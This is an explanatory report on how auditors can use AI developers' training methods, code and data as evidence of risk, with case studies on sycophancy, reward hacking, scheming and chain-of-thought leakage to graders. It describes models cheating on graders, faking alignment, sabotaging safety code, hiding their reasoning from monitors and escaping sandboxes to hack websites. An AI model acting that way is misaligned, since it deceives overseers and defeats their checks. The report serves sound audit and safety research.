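# Outside-the-box information in AI audits: training methods, code, hyperparameters and data as evidence of risk

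## What an auditor can learn beyond the model itself

An external AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system or the company that developed it, carried out against stated criteria by an outside person or organisation. Most external audits have concentrated on the model, with the auditor sending it inputs and studying its outputs. But the company also has information about how it trained the model, including the data it collected, the behaviour it rewarded, the settings it chose and the faults its staff found. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) named an auditor's access to this information "outside-the-box access" and argued that a rigorous audit needs it.

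Suppose an auditor testing a chatbot notices that it flatters people, a fault researchers call sycophancy. It agrees with a user who gets a date wrong, and it praises a business plan that doesn't identify any customers. In her report, she has to say why the model does this, how widespread the behavior is, and whether the fix the developer applied last month worked.

An auditor can learn something about a model's flattery from queries alone. She can ask the same factual question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong answer attached ("I think it's 1917"), and count how often the reply changes. A few hundred such pairs will show that the model flatters users and how often it does so on questions of that sort. They are much less useful for finding the limits of the behavior. As Casper and colleagues point out, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a system without further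 assumptions. The model may behave well on her questions and still flatter people in Polish, on medical matters, or twenty turns into a conversation.

Access to a model's internals would help an auditor check whether it tailors its answers to a user's politics. Casper and colleagues suggest that if no classifier could predict the user's politics from the model's internal representations, the auditor would have stronger evidence against such tailoring than any set of sample answers could provide.

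When a chatbot agrees with users too readily, an auditor who sees only its outputs would mostly be guessing at the cause. The people who rated its answers during training may have preferred agreement. Contractors may have written example conversations that were too eager to please, the company may have rewarded thumbs-up clicks, or someone may have added a line asking for warmth to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. These causes could produce much the same chatbot, but they call for different remedies. An engineer can delete a line from a system prompt in minutes, while correcting biased ratings may mean collecting new ones and training the model again. The auditor can tell the causes apart by reading the rating guidelines, example conversations, reward settings and system prompt.

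The fix is hard to test for a similar reason. Suppose the developer trained the model further on a few thousand questions that used to provoke flattery. If the auditor's test questions resemble those, the model will pass even if it still flatters users on other kinds of questions. With the training set for the fix, and copies of the model from before and after, she can choose questions unlike the developer's and compare the two models' answers.

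### How developers make a model, and the records they keep

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of AI development. Developers and hired data workers begin by collecting text, images and other material from the internet. They clean it, remove duplicates and filter out what they do not want the model to learn. This work leaves lists of sources, filtering code and criteria, and, if the developer was careful, an estimate of how much unwanted material got through.

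The next stage, pretraining, produces a "base model" with broad knowledge by training the model on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers choose the hyperparameters for the run, which are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, the numbers that the model learns. They also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during the run. Pretraining leaves behind code, configuration files, logs, checkpoints and records of the computing power used.

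Post-training then shapes how the base model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example inputs paired with the outputs they want. The records are the examples and the instructions given to the people or models that wrote them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a person, a program that checks a mathematical answer, or a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. The records here include the tasks, the grader, the human ratings and transcripts of the model's attempts. They contain much of what the auditor of the flattering chatbot wants.

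Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. This produces test results for versions of the model that nobody outside the company ever used, along with the prompts, the scoring rules and the decisions that followed.

Finally, the developer builds the model into a product and deploys it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that puts several models, such as GPT-5, behind a chat interface with web access and other components. Evidence from this stage includes the system prompt, filter settings, monitoring logs, incident records and user complaints. It keeps growing because developers keep updating a model after release.

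*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive training data or even basic documentation of training. It also lists many records that an auditor might request, down to approval emails and board minutes.

### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues took three of their terms for audit access from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or some of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer). White-box access is full access to the system. The auditor can see the weights, activations and gradients (which measure how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the result) and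 can fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

Outside-the-box access gives an auditor information about a system's development and deployment. This can include the developer's methods, the source code, the hyperparameters, the training data, the documentation, details of how the system is deployed, and the results of the developer's own tests. The information can range from a model card, which is the developer's published summary, to comprehensive records of training and testing.

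Black-, grey- and white-box access form a ladder, in which each rung includes the one below. Outside-the-box access is on a separate axis, and the reason is visible in the techniques that Casper and colleagues match to each type:

| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets, hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by output probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | No |
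| Gradient-based attacks, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | No |
| Evaluation of methodology, evaluation of data, use of source code | No | No | No | Yes |

An auditor with all of a model's weights still cannot evaluate the methodology or data behind it, while one with every document but no model cannot run a single test question. This follows partly from the definitions of white-box and outside-the-box access, but the gap exists in practice too. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, yet may know almost nothing about its training data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people can extract some training data by querying a model. A recovered passage is good evidence that the passage was in the data, but it doesn't show what else was there, what the developer removed, or why.

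Other writers define these categories differently. Akula and Garibay (2021), in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, use a single seven-level scale, with training data available from the third level up and "white-box" at the top, where the auditor sees almost everything the development team sees. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts the training procedure and source code as white-box but typically leaves out the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the data as well. Brundage and colleagues keep outside-the-box access separate but include custom fine-tuning in it, which Casper and colleagues count as a white-box technique. So a reader who learns only that an audit was "white-box" cannot tell whether the auditor saw the training data. Separating outside-the-box access from access to the model is more useful here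 because a company can grant either without the other. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also separate model access from model information, and treat the time an evaluator gets as a third category.

Casper and colleagues see three uses for development information, whichever item it is.

1. **Designing and running tests.** Fine-tuning a model well takes code and hyperparameters that a developer may have spent weeks or months getting right, and an auditor who can borrow them need not start from scratch. If she knows what the developer has already tested, she can test something else.
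2. **Giving clues to possible problems.** If the people who supplied training data were an unrepresentative group, that points to particular social biases worth testing for.
3. **Tracing a known problem to its source.** The auditor can follow a fault back to a dataset or a decision, and see how the developer responded when its own staff found it.

### Risks from method and risks from data

A problem that an auditor finds in a model may come from the training method, meaning what the developer rewarded or what shortcut it took, or from the training data. If a chatbot flatters users because the company rewarded thumbs-up clicks, searching the pretraining text for fawning prose would turn up nothing relevant. If the chatbot learned to flatter from thousands of fawning example conversations, the training procedure could be entirely ordinary, and the auditor would have to read the examples.

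Human ratings are both at once. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how they can make a model more sycophantic. Raters compare pairs of answers. The developer fits a reward model that gives higher scores to the answers raters prefer, then trains the chatbot to earn high scores without straying too far from where it started. For a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and for light training, the change in how often the model endorses that belief is approximately

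β × Cov(A, r)

Here A is 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, r is the answer's learned reward, and β is the strength of the training. The covariance runs over the answers the model would have given beforehand. If agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones, the covariance is positive and training increases the flattery. If they earn less, training reduces it. The ratings thus largely determine the direction, and a setting that the developer chose determines the size. (Under heavy training a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction, so the average is not always a safe guide.)

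To measure how often rewards favour agreeing with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot produce several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidate answers grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. An auditor with access to the developer's reward model could repeat the measurement.

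They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because people favour replies that match their own mistakes. They did not test this, but even such a small detail of procedure might matter, and an auditor would have to look for it in the instructions to raters.

### What the case for access depends on

The argument for giving auditors development information holds only if the information is relevant to risk, auditors can use it, it is true and complete, and companies can share it without unacceptable downsides.

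The easiest claim to support is that outside-the-box information bears on risk, at least where trouble starts before there is a finished model to test. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, because it evaluates models for signs that they deceive or undermine their developers and wants to do that work from inside the companies. But its reasoning holds for some claims. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the first claim a developer must be able to make is that training did not give the model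 an incentive to subvert its developers. Good behaviour in a final test does not establish this, because the claim is about how the model was trained.

It is less certain whether auditors can use the information they get. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit while varying the auditor's model access, number of queries and computing power. Deeper access was decisive for detecting a developer who had tampered with the evidence, but queries and computing power mattered more for estimating unfairness between two groups. Access to a single hidden layer made the crucial difference in detecting lies by language models, and further access did not always help with unfamiliar types of lie. The study did not vary access to documentation or logs, so the results are not direct evidence about development records, but they are a reason to doubt that more information is always better. Auditors'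 expertise is another constraint. After the evaluation group METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach, since most of the skill in getting models to perform at their limits is within AI companies.

Auditors have the least control over the premise that the information is true and complete, because the company usually chooses what to hand over. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation (a formal statement without the underlying evidence) that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement is useful if true. Brundage and colleagues define a level of assurance at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, and say it is not yet feasible.

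Charnock and colleagues warn that full disclosure could show competitors how a company selects its data, help attackers get round its safeguards, and take up staff time, but they think protections used in other industries can probably contain these risks. Companies have begun to act as if they agree. In September 2026 the heads of frontier AI companies committed to hosting embedded assessments. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes these as giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, staff and documentation. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Under one of them, six Apollo Research staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining among other things whether training rewards subversion (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Their access is "scoped", however. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements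 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

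## Training methodology: what was rewarded, in what order, and how problems were handled

A developer's training methodology is its choice of which behaviour to reward and how heavily, which stages to run in which order, and what to do when something went wrong. The code carries out these choices using the data. For example, rewarding a chatbot for answers that users like is a choice of method, the program that turns each thumbs-up into a number is code, and the thumbs-ups are data. Errors in the code can still undermine a sound method. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* recounts that Anthropic did not intend to score its models' reasoning text, but errors in several training runs let that text influence the reward.

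An auditor studying a developer's method would want answers to at least these questions:

- What did the grader score? A grader that checks only whether a program passes its tests also rewards programs that trick the tests.
- Who were the human raters, and what did the developer tell them to look for? Customers clicking a thumbs-up button may reward different answers from doctors following a medical checklist.
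- Did any grader score the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts? If so, the model may have learned to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the text a poorer guide to why it acted as it did.
- Which stages followed which? Later training can cover up a habit from an earlier stage without removing it.
- What did the developer change after a warning sign?

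### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of how it trained and tested the update.

OpenAI trains such updates by supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses, followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Staff often test small changes to this process separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down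 ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The formula from Shapira and colleagues in the previous section shows how this could happen. Under light training, sycophancy rises if the covariance between agreeing with a user's mistake (A) and the reward is positive. If the reward is a weighted sum of a primary signal r₁ and a user-feedback signal r₂, then

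Cov(A, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) = w₁ Cov(A, r₁) + w₂ Cov(A, r₂)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal discourages agreement (covariance −0.03) and the feedback signal encourages it (+0.05). With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is −0.014 and training reduces sycophancy. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the total is +0.002 and training increases it, even though neither signal has changed. An auditor who knew only that OpenAI used both signals would need the weights to tell whether training would increase or reduce sycophancy. OpenAI did not include them in its account.

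Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and users who tried it in an A/B test against the old version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said that it "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the favourable results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

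The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, after two days of monitoring. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

If an outside auditor had known these facts about the training method a week earlier, the obvious place to start would have been the new reward signal. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the company was judging the model partly by the same kind of signal it had just used in training. An auditor who noticed this would have given the favourable A/B result little weight and tested for ways a model can please people while serving them badly. She could have asked factual questions that included a mistaken belief, or played a user who was furious with a relative or about to quit a job on a whim. Because the update also changed memory,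 she could have repeated the conversations with memory on and off. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Because staff had tested the changes one at a time, she could also have asked for versions of the model with each change alone and compared them with the combined version.

This is easy to say in hindsight. OpenAI's own staff had all of this information and had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. An auditor might have made the same mistake, though she would have had less reason to want the launch to go ahead.

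The description of a fix can also be too vague for an auditor to use. In its first, shorter post about the episode, OpenAI promised to refine its "core training techniques" and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. An auditor checking the next version would need to know which techniques OpenAI meant.

### Cheating that spreads

In the GPT-4o case, the model learned roughly what its new reward encouraged, but sometimes a model learns a good deal more. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task. It examined whether a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks would also become misaligned in other ways, acting against its developers' intentions.

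The researchers began with a pretrained model and taught it about ways to cheat, in most runs by training it further on synthetic documents that described them. One trick was to end a Python program early with an exit code that signals success, so that the grader records a pass even though the tests never ran. The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to such tricks.

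The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, its scores on tests of other misbehaviour got worse, although nothing in the training had rewarded that misbehaviour. When the researchers asked it simple questions, such as what its goals were, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they asked it to help with code for their own safety research, a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

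After the model had learned to cheat, the researchers gave it standard safety training on chat-style prompts. It then behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, where it used tools and took actions. An auditor who knows that chat-style safety training came last, after reinforcement learning on coding tasks with weak graders, therefore has a specific reason to test the model as an agent. The researchers also tried adding a line to the training prompt that told the model cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. Two training runs with the same tasks and grader could therefore produce models that cheat equally often on coding tasks but behave very differently elsewhere, because of one line in a prompt that a summary of the method would probably leave out.

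The researchers made the cheating likely by supplying the tricks and picking weak tasks, so their percentages are little guide to how often this happens in ordinary training. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic later trained an early snapshot of its model Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward. The resulting model cheated more widely whenever a task involved some notion of reward or a grader. When told that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done or override the monitor. But it still appeared fairly well aligned where there was no sign of a grader. It isn't clear why the misbehaviour was narrower than in the earlier experiment. For now, an auditor who finds that a developer rewarded cheating should test for wider misbehaviour but not assume it is there.

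Apollo Research notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that their models reason about graders during reinforcement learning, and that this tendency appears to increase over training. A model that has learned to work out what a grader rewards may do the same in an auditor's test if it recognises the test as one. An auditor who has a description of the grader used in training can write tasks in which the user's request conflicts with what that grader would probably reward, and run them on checkpoints from early and late in training. If the later checkpoints more often do what the grader would reward, she can learn less from good scores on tests that resemble training tasks.

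### Training-run assessments

These questions concern events during training, but most external testing begins after training is over. Apollo Research proposes that third parties carry out "training-run assessments", in-depth studies of the post-training that leads up to a release, and intends to conduct them itself. The proposal has three parts, which might need different skills and different organisations.

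In checkpoint tests, the evaluator tests the model at different points in training without seeing the training data. Apollo would look mainly for long-term goals, power-seeking and "instrumental training-gaming", in which a model behaves well during training so that training will not change its goals. The evaluator could send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, but Apollo prefers that evaluators query the checkpoints directly, so they can follow up on anything odd. Either way, evaluators need the raw chain of thought.

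Data inspections go further and cover the fine-tuning examples, the reinforcement learning tasks and graders, and the transcripts of the model's attempts. Unlike checkpoint tests, they can establish whether a model that fakes good behaviour in an evaluator's artificial scenario also did so on its actual training tasks and received reward for it. Faking in the artificial scenario is worrying, but being rewarded for it in training would be much worse. An inspection may also show where the behaviour came from. A single bad set of examples is probably easier to fix than a slight pressure spread across hundreds of tasks. Apollo's proposal reports an impression that developers' employees usually expect to find a local cause, and a worry that they have an incentive to find one.

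Apollo suggests starting small, with two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently. For example, the later one might mention graders far more often. The developer would share only the training data used between the two checkpoints. To interpret that data, the evaluators would still need some details of the training method, such as how the developer calculates rewards and whether it discards bad attempts or gives them low scores.

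For a process review, the developer keeps a log of its decisions during the run, which the evaluator then reads. Each time the developer adds a dataset, changes a task or goes back to an earlier checkpoint, it records what staff had seen and what they did about it. Apollo expects companies to find this log much easier to share than their training data, and the auditor could use it to answer the last question on their list.

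Apollo argues that even someone who has inspected all the data needs the log, because a developer's repairs can themselves act as a kind of training. Suppose staff notice the model reasoning about how to fool a grader. They can repair the grader and restart from a checkpoint before the trouble began. Or they can leave the grader alone and train the model on examples of more wholesome reasoning, adding more if the worrying text returns. Each step of this second approach may be reasonable, but it ends when the text disappears, whether or not the tendency behind it has gone.

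Suppose, using invented figures, that each new dataset has a 20% chance of removing the tendency, a 5% chance of removing only the text that reveals it, and a 75% chance of doing nothing. The chance of ending up with a hidden problem is 5% if the developer tries one dataset, but 20% if they keep trying until that text disappears, since 0.05 ÷ (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.2. The risk rises even though nobody set out to train the model to hide anything. Apollo writes that, after enough rounds, this process becomes hard to distinguish from training directly against the chain of thought.

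An auditor reading the log would therefore want to know what kind of repair the developer made each time, as well as the number of repairs. Fixing a faulty grader and going back to an earlier checkpoint removes the incentive to cheat. Adding nicer-looking examples may affect only what the model writes. Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how much of this pressure is acceptable, so an auditor could describe it but not judge it against an agreed standard. Developers also have a reason to play down the pressure, and if they write the log themselves, they might leave out repairs they would rather not discuss.

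### Would scheming show during training and vanish later?

Apollo wants these assessments mainly because of scheming, which it defines as an AI covertly pursuing misaligned goals while deliberately concealing its intentions or abilities from its developers. If tests on the final model can detect scheming, there is much less need to study the model's training. Apollo's proposal therefore depends on scheming being detectable at some point during post-training and much harder to detect by the end. Its author is "very uncertain" and puts the probability that both hold at a little over 50%.

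Apollo argues that scheming would show early. On this account, a model trained on long tasks learns to plan towards goals, and picks up some goal its developers did not want. Pursuing that goal openly would reduce its reward on certain training tasks, so it tries behaving as its developers want, gets rewarded and does it again. At first this is difficult, so the model has to reason it through in its chain of thought, where someone could read it. Apollo cites the legible reasoning about graders that developers have already found, and the MacDiarmid study, in which a model that learned to cheat misbehaved in many visible ways at once.

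Both are reasonable evidence that bad habits can be visible while they form. But Apollo acknowledges that no one has yet watched a schemer emerge in real training, and a model that reasons about graders need not have any long-term goal. The argument also assumes that the developer has kept the chain of thought readable. It would fail if the developer had scored the reasoning early in reinforcement learning, or had repeatedly trained new models on outputs from older ones whose reasoning was already illegible or unfaithful. An auditor could check whether the assumption holds for a particular model, because these are facts about how it was trained. Apollo also sets aside the possibility, which it thinks unlikely, that scheming arises in pretraining, in which case there might be no visible sign of it at any stage.

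The argument that the evidence would later fade is more speculative. Training punishes visible misbehaviour, so a schemer that survived it would misbehave only in narrow circumstances. If it was caught when it thought no one was looking, it would learn to be more cautious. The evidence in its written reasoning might fade too. Developers often penalise long chains of thought, which encourages a model to stop spelling out routine steps, and training it to sound helpful and harmless may soften how it words the rest. Apollo is less confident in the argument about written reasoning than in the one about behaviour. Its one recent observation is that, on its tests for covert actions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention that it was being tested. Apollo suggests that GPT-5.6 may now recognise tests so easily that it no longer needs to write this down, but the same result would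 appear if it recognised tests less often.

A bit over 50% seems a fair estimate, maybe a generous one, for an argument with this many untested steps. That is still high enough to justify examining checkpoints, especially as evaluators could work while training continues and so need not delay the release. Finding a checkpoint that plots against its training would be strong evidence of a problem, even if the final model seems fine. It would be weaker evidence of safety if they found nothing, since a model could scheme undetectably at every stage.

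### Training method in a developer's argument that risk is low

Developers already use facts about training methods in their own risk assessments. The "training monitoring" section of Anthropic's risk update for Claude Mythos Preview covers checks on training tasks and data and ends with a conclusion about the whole training process. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* gives training incentives as one reason to expect that models will not sabotage the company's work. The August 2026 *Risk Report* sets out the argument as numbered claims, which makes it easier to see what each claim depends on.

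Claim 3 is that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models the report covers, which include Claude Mythos 5 and a model used only inside Anthropic. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so it should turn up in training or testing. It is "unknown" if Anthropic has no reason to think it exists, and "severe" if it could contribute to one of the report's routes to catastrophe. Anthropic supports claim 3 with four other claims. Claim 3.1 relies on experience with earlier models, claims 3.2 and 3.3 are about training, and claim 3.4 relies on tests of the current models.

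Claim 3.2 draws on experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned. The resulting models misbehaved broadly, but not subtly. Anthropic infers that ordinary training is unlikely to produce misalignment on that scale by accident, and that staff would probably notice if it did. It rates hidden pervasive misalignment "somewhat unlikely" on this evidence.

Claim 3.2 could be wrong for several reasons. The MacDiarmid study produced broad misalignment from real production tasks once the model knew how to cheat, which suggests that elaborate sabotage may not be necessary. The experiments could also have missed the most relevant cases, because researchers who judge an experiment by visible misbehaviour may discard a subtly misaligned model as a failure. And Anthropic may not have searched very widely. Mowshowitz reports that in one experiment it asked Claude to look for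 new kinds of data that would make models misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones, and staff discovered this only three days later, when they read its notebook. It is unclear whether that experiment contributed to claim 3.2, but an auditor should ask which methods Anthropic tried and whether people or a model chose them. Anthropic itself became less confident in the claim after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

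Claim 3.3, which is about the training Anthropic actually used, also reaches only "somewhat unlikely". Its central idea is that a model is very unlikely to misbehave broadly after release if it never did anything similar in training. One relevant check looks for tasks that might teach a model to seek power. A Claude Mythos model reviews the reinforcement learning tasks using a long questionnaire. Questions include whether a task rewards gaining influence or resources as a means to an end.

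This check works only if models solve the tasks as their designers intended. Mowshowitz objects that a task may be impossible to do honestly, or may have a loophole that the questionnaire misses. The reward may then encourage behavior very different from what the task description suggests. An auditor could compare the questionnaire results with transcripts of high-scoring attempts, which would show how models earned their reward.

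A lack of visible problems in training is also evidence of a safe model only if someone was watching for them. If Apollo is right that scheming would be visible at some point in training, that supports claim 3.3, but only if staff read the right transcripts and then fixed the cause rather than the symptom. There is reason to doubt the monitoring. Anthropic corrected its Mythos Preview update to say that it had red-teamed (attacked, to look for weaknesses) one key component of its monitoring system for reinforcement learning, not the full system. Mowshowitz also points out that in more than 140,000 evaluation runs Anthropic's models had internet access that the company did not intend. In three of the resulting incidents they hacked real websites, and Anthropic noticed only during a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Those were evaluations rather than training, but they weaken the claim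 that staff would notice problems.

Two claims rated "somewhat unlikely" can help support a conclusion of "very unlikely" if they are independent. If each one halves the odds of hidden misalignment, together they cut the odds to a quarter, but they might only halve the odds if both would fail for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if its models turned out to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the company's oversight. A model that could hide its reasoning might go unnoticed in the experiments behind claim 3.2 and the monitoring behind claim 3.3, and might also do well in the tests behind claim 3.4. Those tests have another weakness because, as Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), it is hard to tell whether a company's training process simply taught its models to game alignment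 benchmarks.

Outsiders can't currently settle much of this. Mowshowitz found claims 3.2 and 3.3 especially hard to evaluate from outside, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is based only on the company's internal version of the report. To test claim 3.3 properly, an auditor would need to see which tasks the questionnaire flagged and what Anthropic did about them, how much of the training its monitors covered, and every case in which staff changed the run after seeing something worrying. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the recent incidents. An auditor assessing the next models would want to know what the companies did with the extra time, and whether they corrected the rewards or mainly trained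 the models to stop showing the worrying behaviour.

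## Source code and hyperparameters: what was actually run

The source code and its settings determine what the computers did during training. This can differ from the training method the developer intended and described, and the company may not notice for months. An auditor can look for such differences in several kinds of program.

Training code gives each stretch of text a loss weight. At 1 the model learns to produce the text, and at 0 it only reads the text as context. While training Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic used a dataset of conversations in which the assistant had already misbehaved, so that the model would learn to admit it. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by Mowshowitz, a bug gave every assistant turn a loss weight of 1, so the model learned the misbehaviour as well as the confession. It became about twice as likely to continue harmful text that someone else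 had written as its own words as Mythos Preview had been at a comparable point. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before the dataset was introduced. An auditor could have read an accurate description of the dataset, and every conversation in it, without finding the bug.

An auditor can read the grader code, which computes the reward, to look for shortcuts before a model finds them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, describes a check of this kind. Before training, the company examines its RL environments (tasks together with their tools and graders) for exploitable graders and for prompts that don't match what the grader rewards. The check caught many faults but missed some, and Anthropic has not measured how well it works.

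Anthropic filters public alignment tests out of its training data using canary strings, unique markers that test developers put in their files. A filter that looks only for the marker will miss a copy of the test that someone pasted into a forum without it. An auditor can check for this weakness by reading a few lines of the filter's code.

The test harness runs the model on a test and sets its tools, time limit and network connection. In the evaluation runs described in the previous section, models had unintended internet access, and the mistake was in the harness configuration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later review that found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic has since added a deliberately misconfigured test, a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the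 permitted area.

Finally, the deployment scaffold connects the model to users, tools and safety filters. For almost a year, Anthropic ran conversations from a human-feedback vendor without its biological-weapons classifiers because the traffic carried an "internal use" flag. According to Mowshowitz, this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. An auditor testing the public product would have found the classifiers working, and would have needed the routing code to learn that some traffic bypassed them.

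### The reward code that could read the model's reasoning

Anthropic states that it does not train its models against monitors that read their chain of thought, with two exceptions. In one, filters that could read the reasoning helped select some of the supervised fine-tuning data. The other was a mistake, and it is the clearest published example of training code doing something its developer did not intend.

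After each attempt at a task, a program assembles the text that the grader will score. That text should include the answer and the actions but not the reasoning. In some of Mythos Preview's environments, a technical error gave the reward code access to the reasoning. Such an error might be a single wrong word in the program, such as `grade(transcript)` instead of `grade(answer)`. The error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, all of them in operating graphical interfaces, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

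The harm depends on what the reward code did with the extra text. A program that compares a final number with an answer key would ignore it. But in some cases the reasoning reached reward models based on human preferences, which could have given higher scores to reasoning that read well. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested a much stronger version of this pressure in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They penalised a model whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. The model kept cheating, but the intention largely disappeared from its reasoning. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but because the penalty was deliberate and direct, it is poor evidence of how much an accidental exposure matters.

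The evidence for Mythos Preview is mixed. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, its success rate on transcripts with long reasoning was about 3.8%, up from roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic thought it plausible that the error had contributed, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, which alone could explain the rise. In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did no worse. This is evidence against a code hidden in the wording, but the model could still have left things out of its reasoning.

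By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed that the exposure had substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview by reading the model's reasoning. The company wrote that it had thought it had removed almost all the leaks, "only to discover additional sources of CoT leakage in further analysis". Its new estimate for Mythos Preview was 5.1%, lower than the April figure, perhaps because it counted only the episodes that Anthropic went on to train on. Mowshowitz treats all the new figures as lower bounds.

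Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the company could have caught the 8% error cheaply. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to use untrusted AI safely, estimates that someone who read 100 random samples of the grader's input would probably have seen it, provided that they knew to look for reasoning. The arithmetic supports this. If a share p of inputs contains reasoning, the chance that at least one of n random samples does is

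1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which for 8% and 100 samples is 99.98%. Applied to Anthropic's August estimates, the same check does less well:

| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning | Chance that 100 samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |

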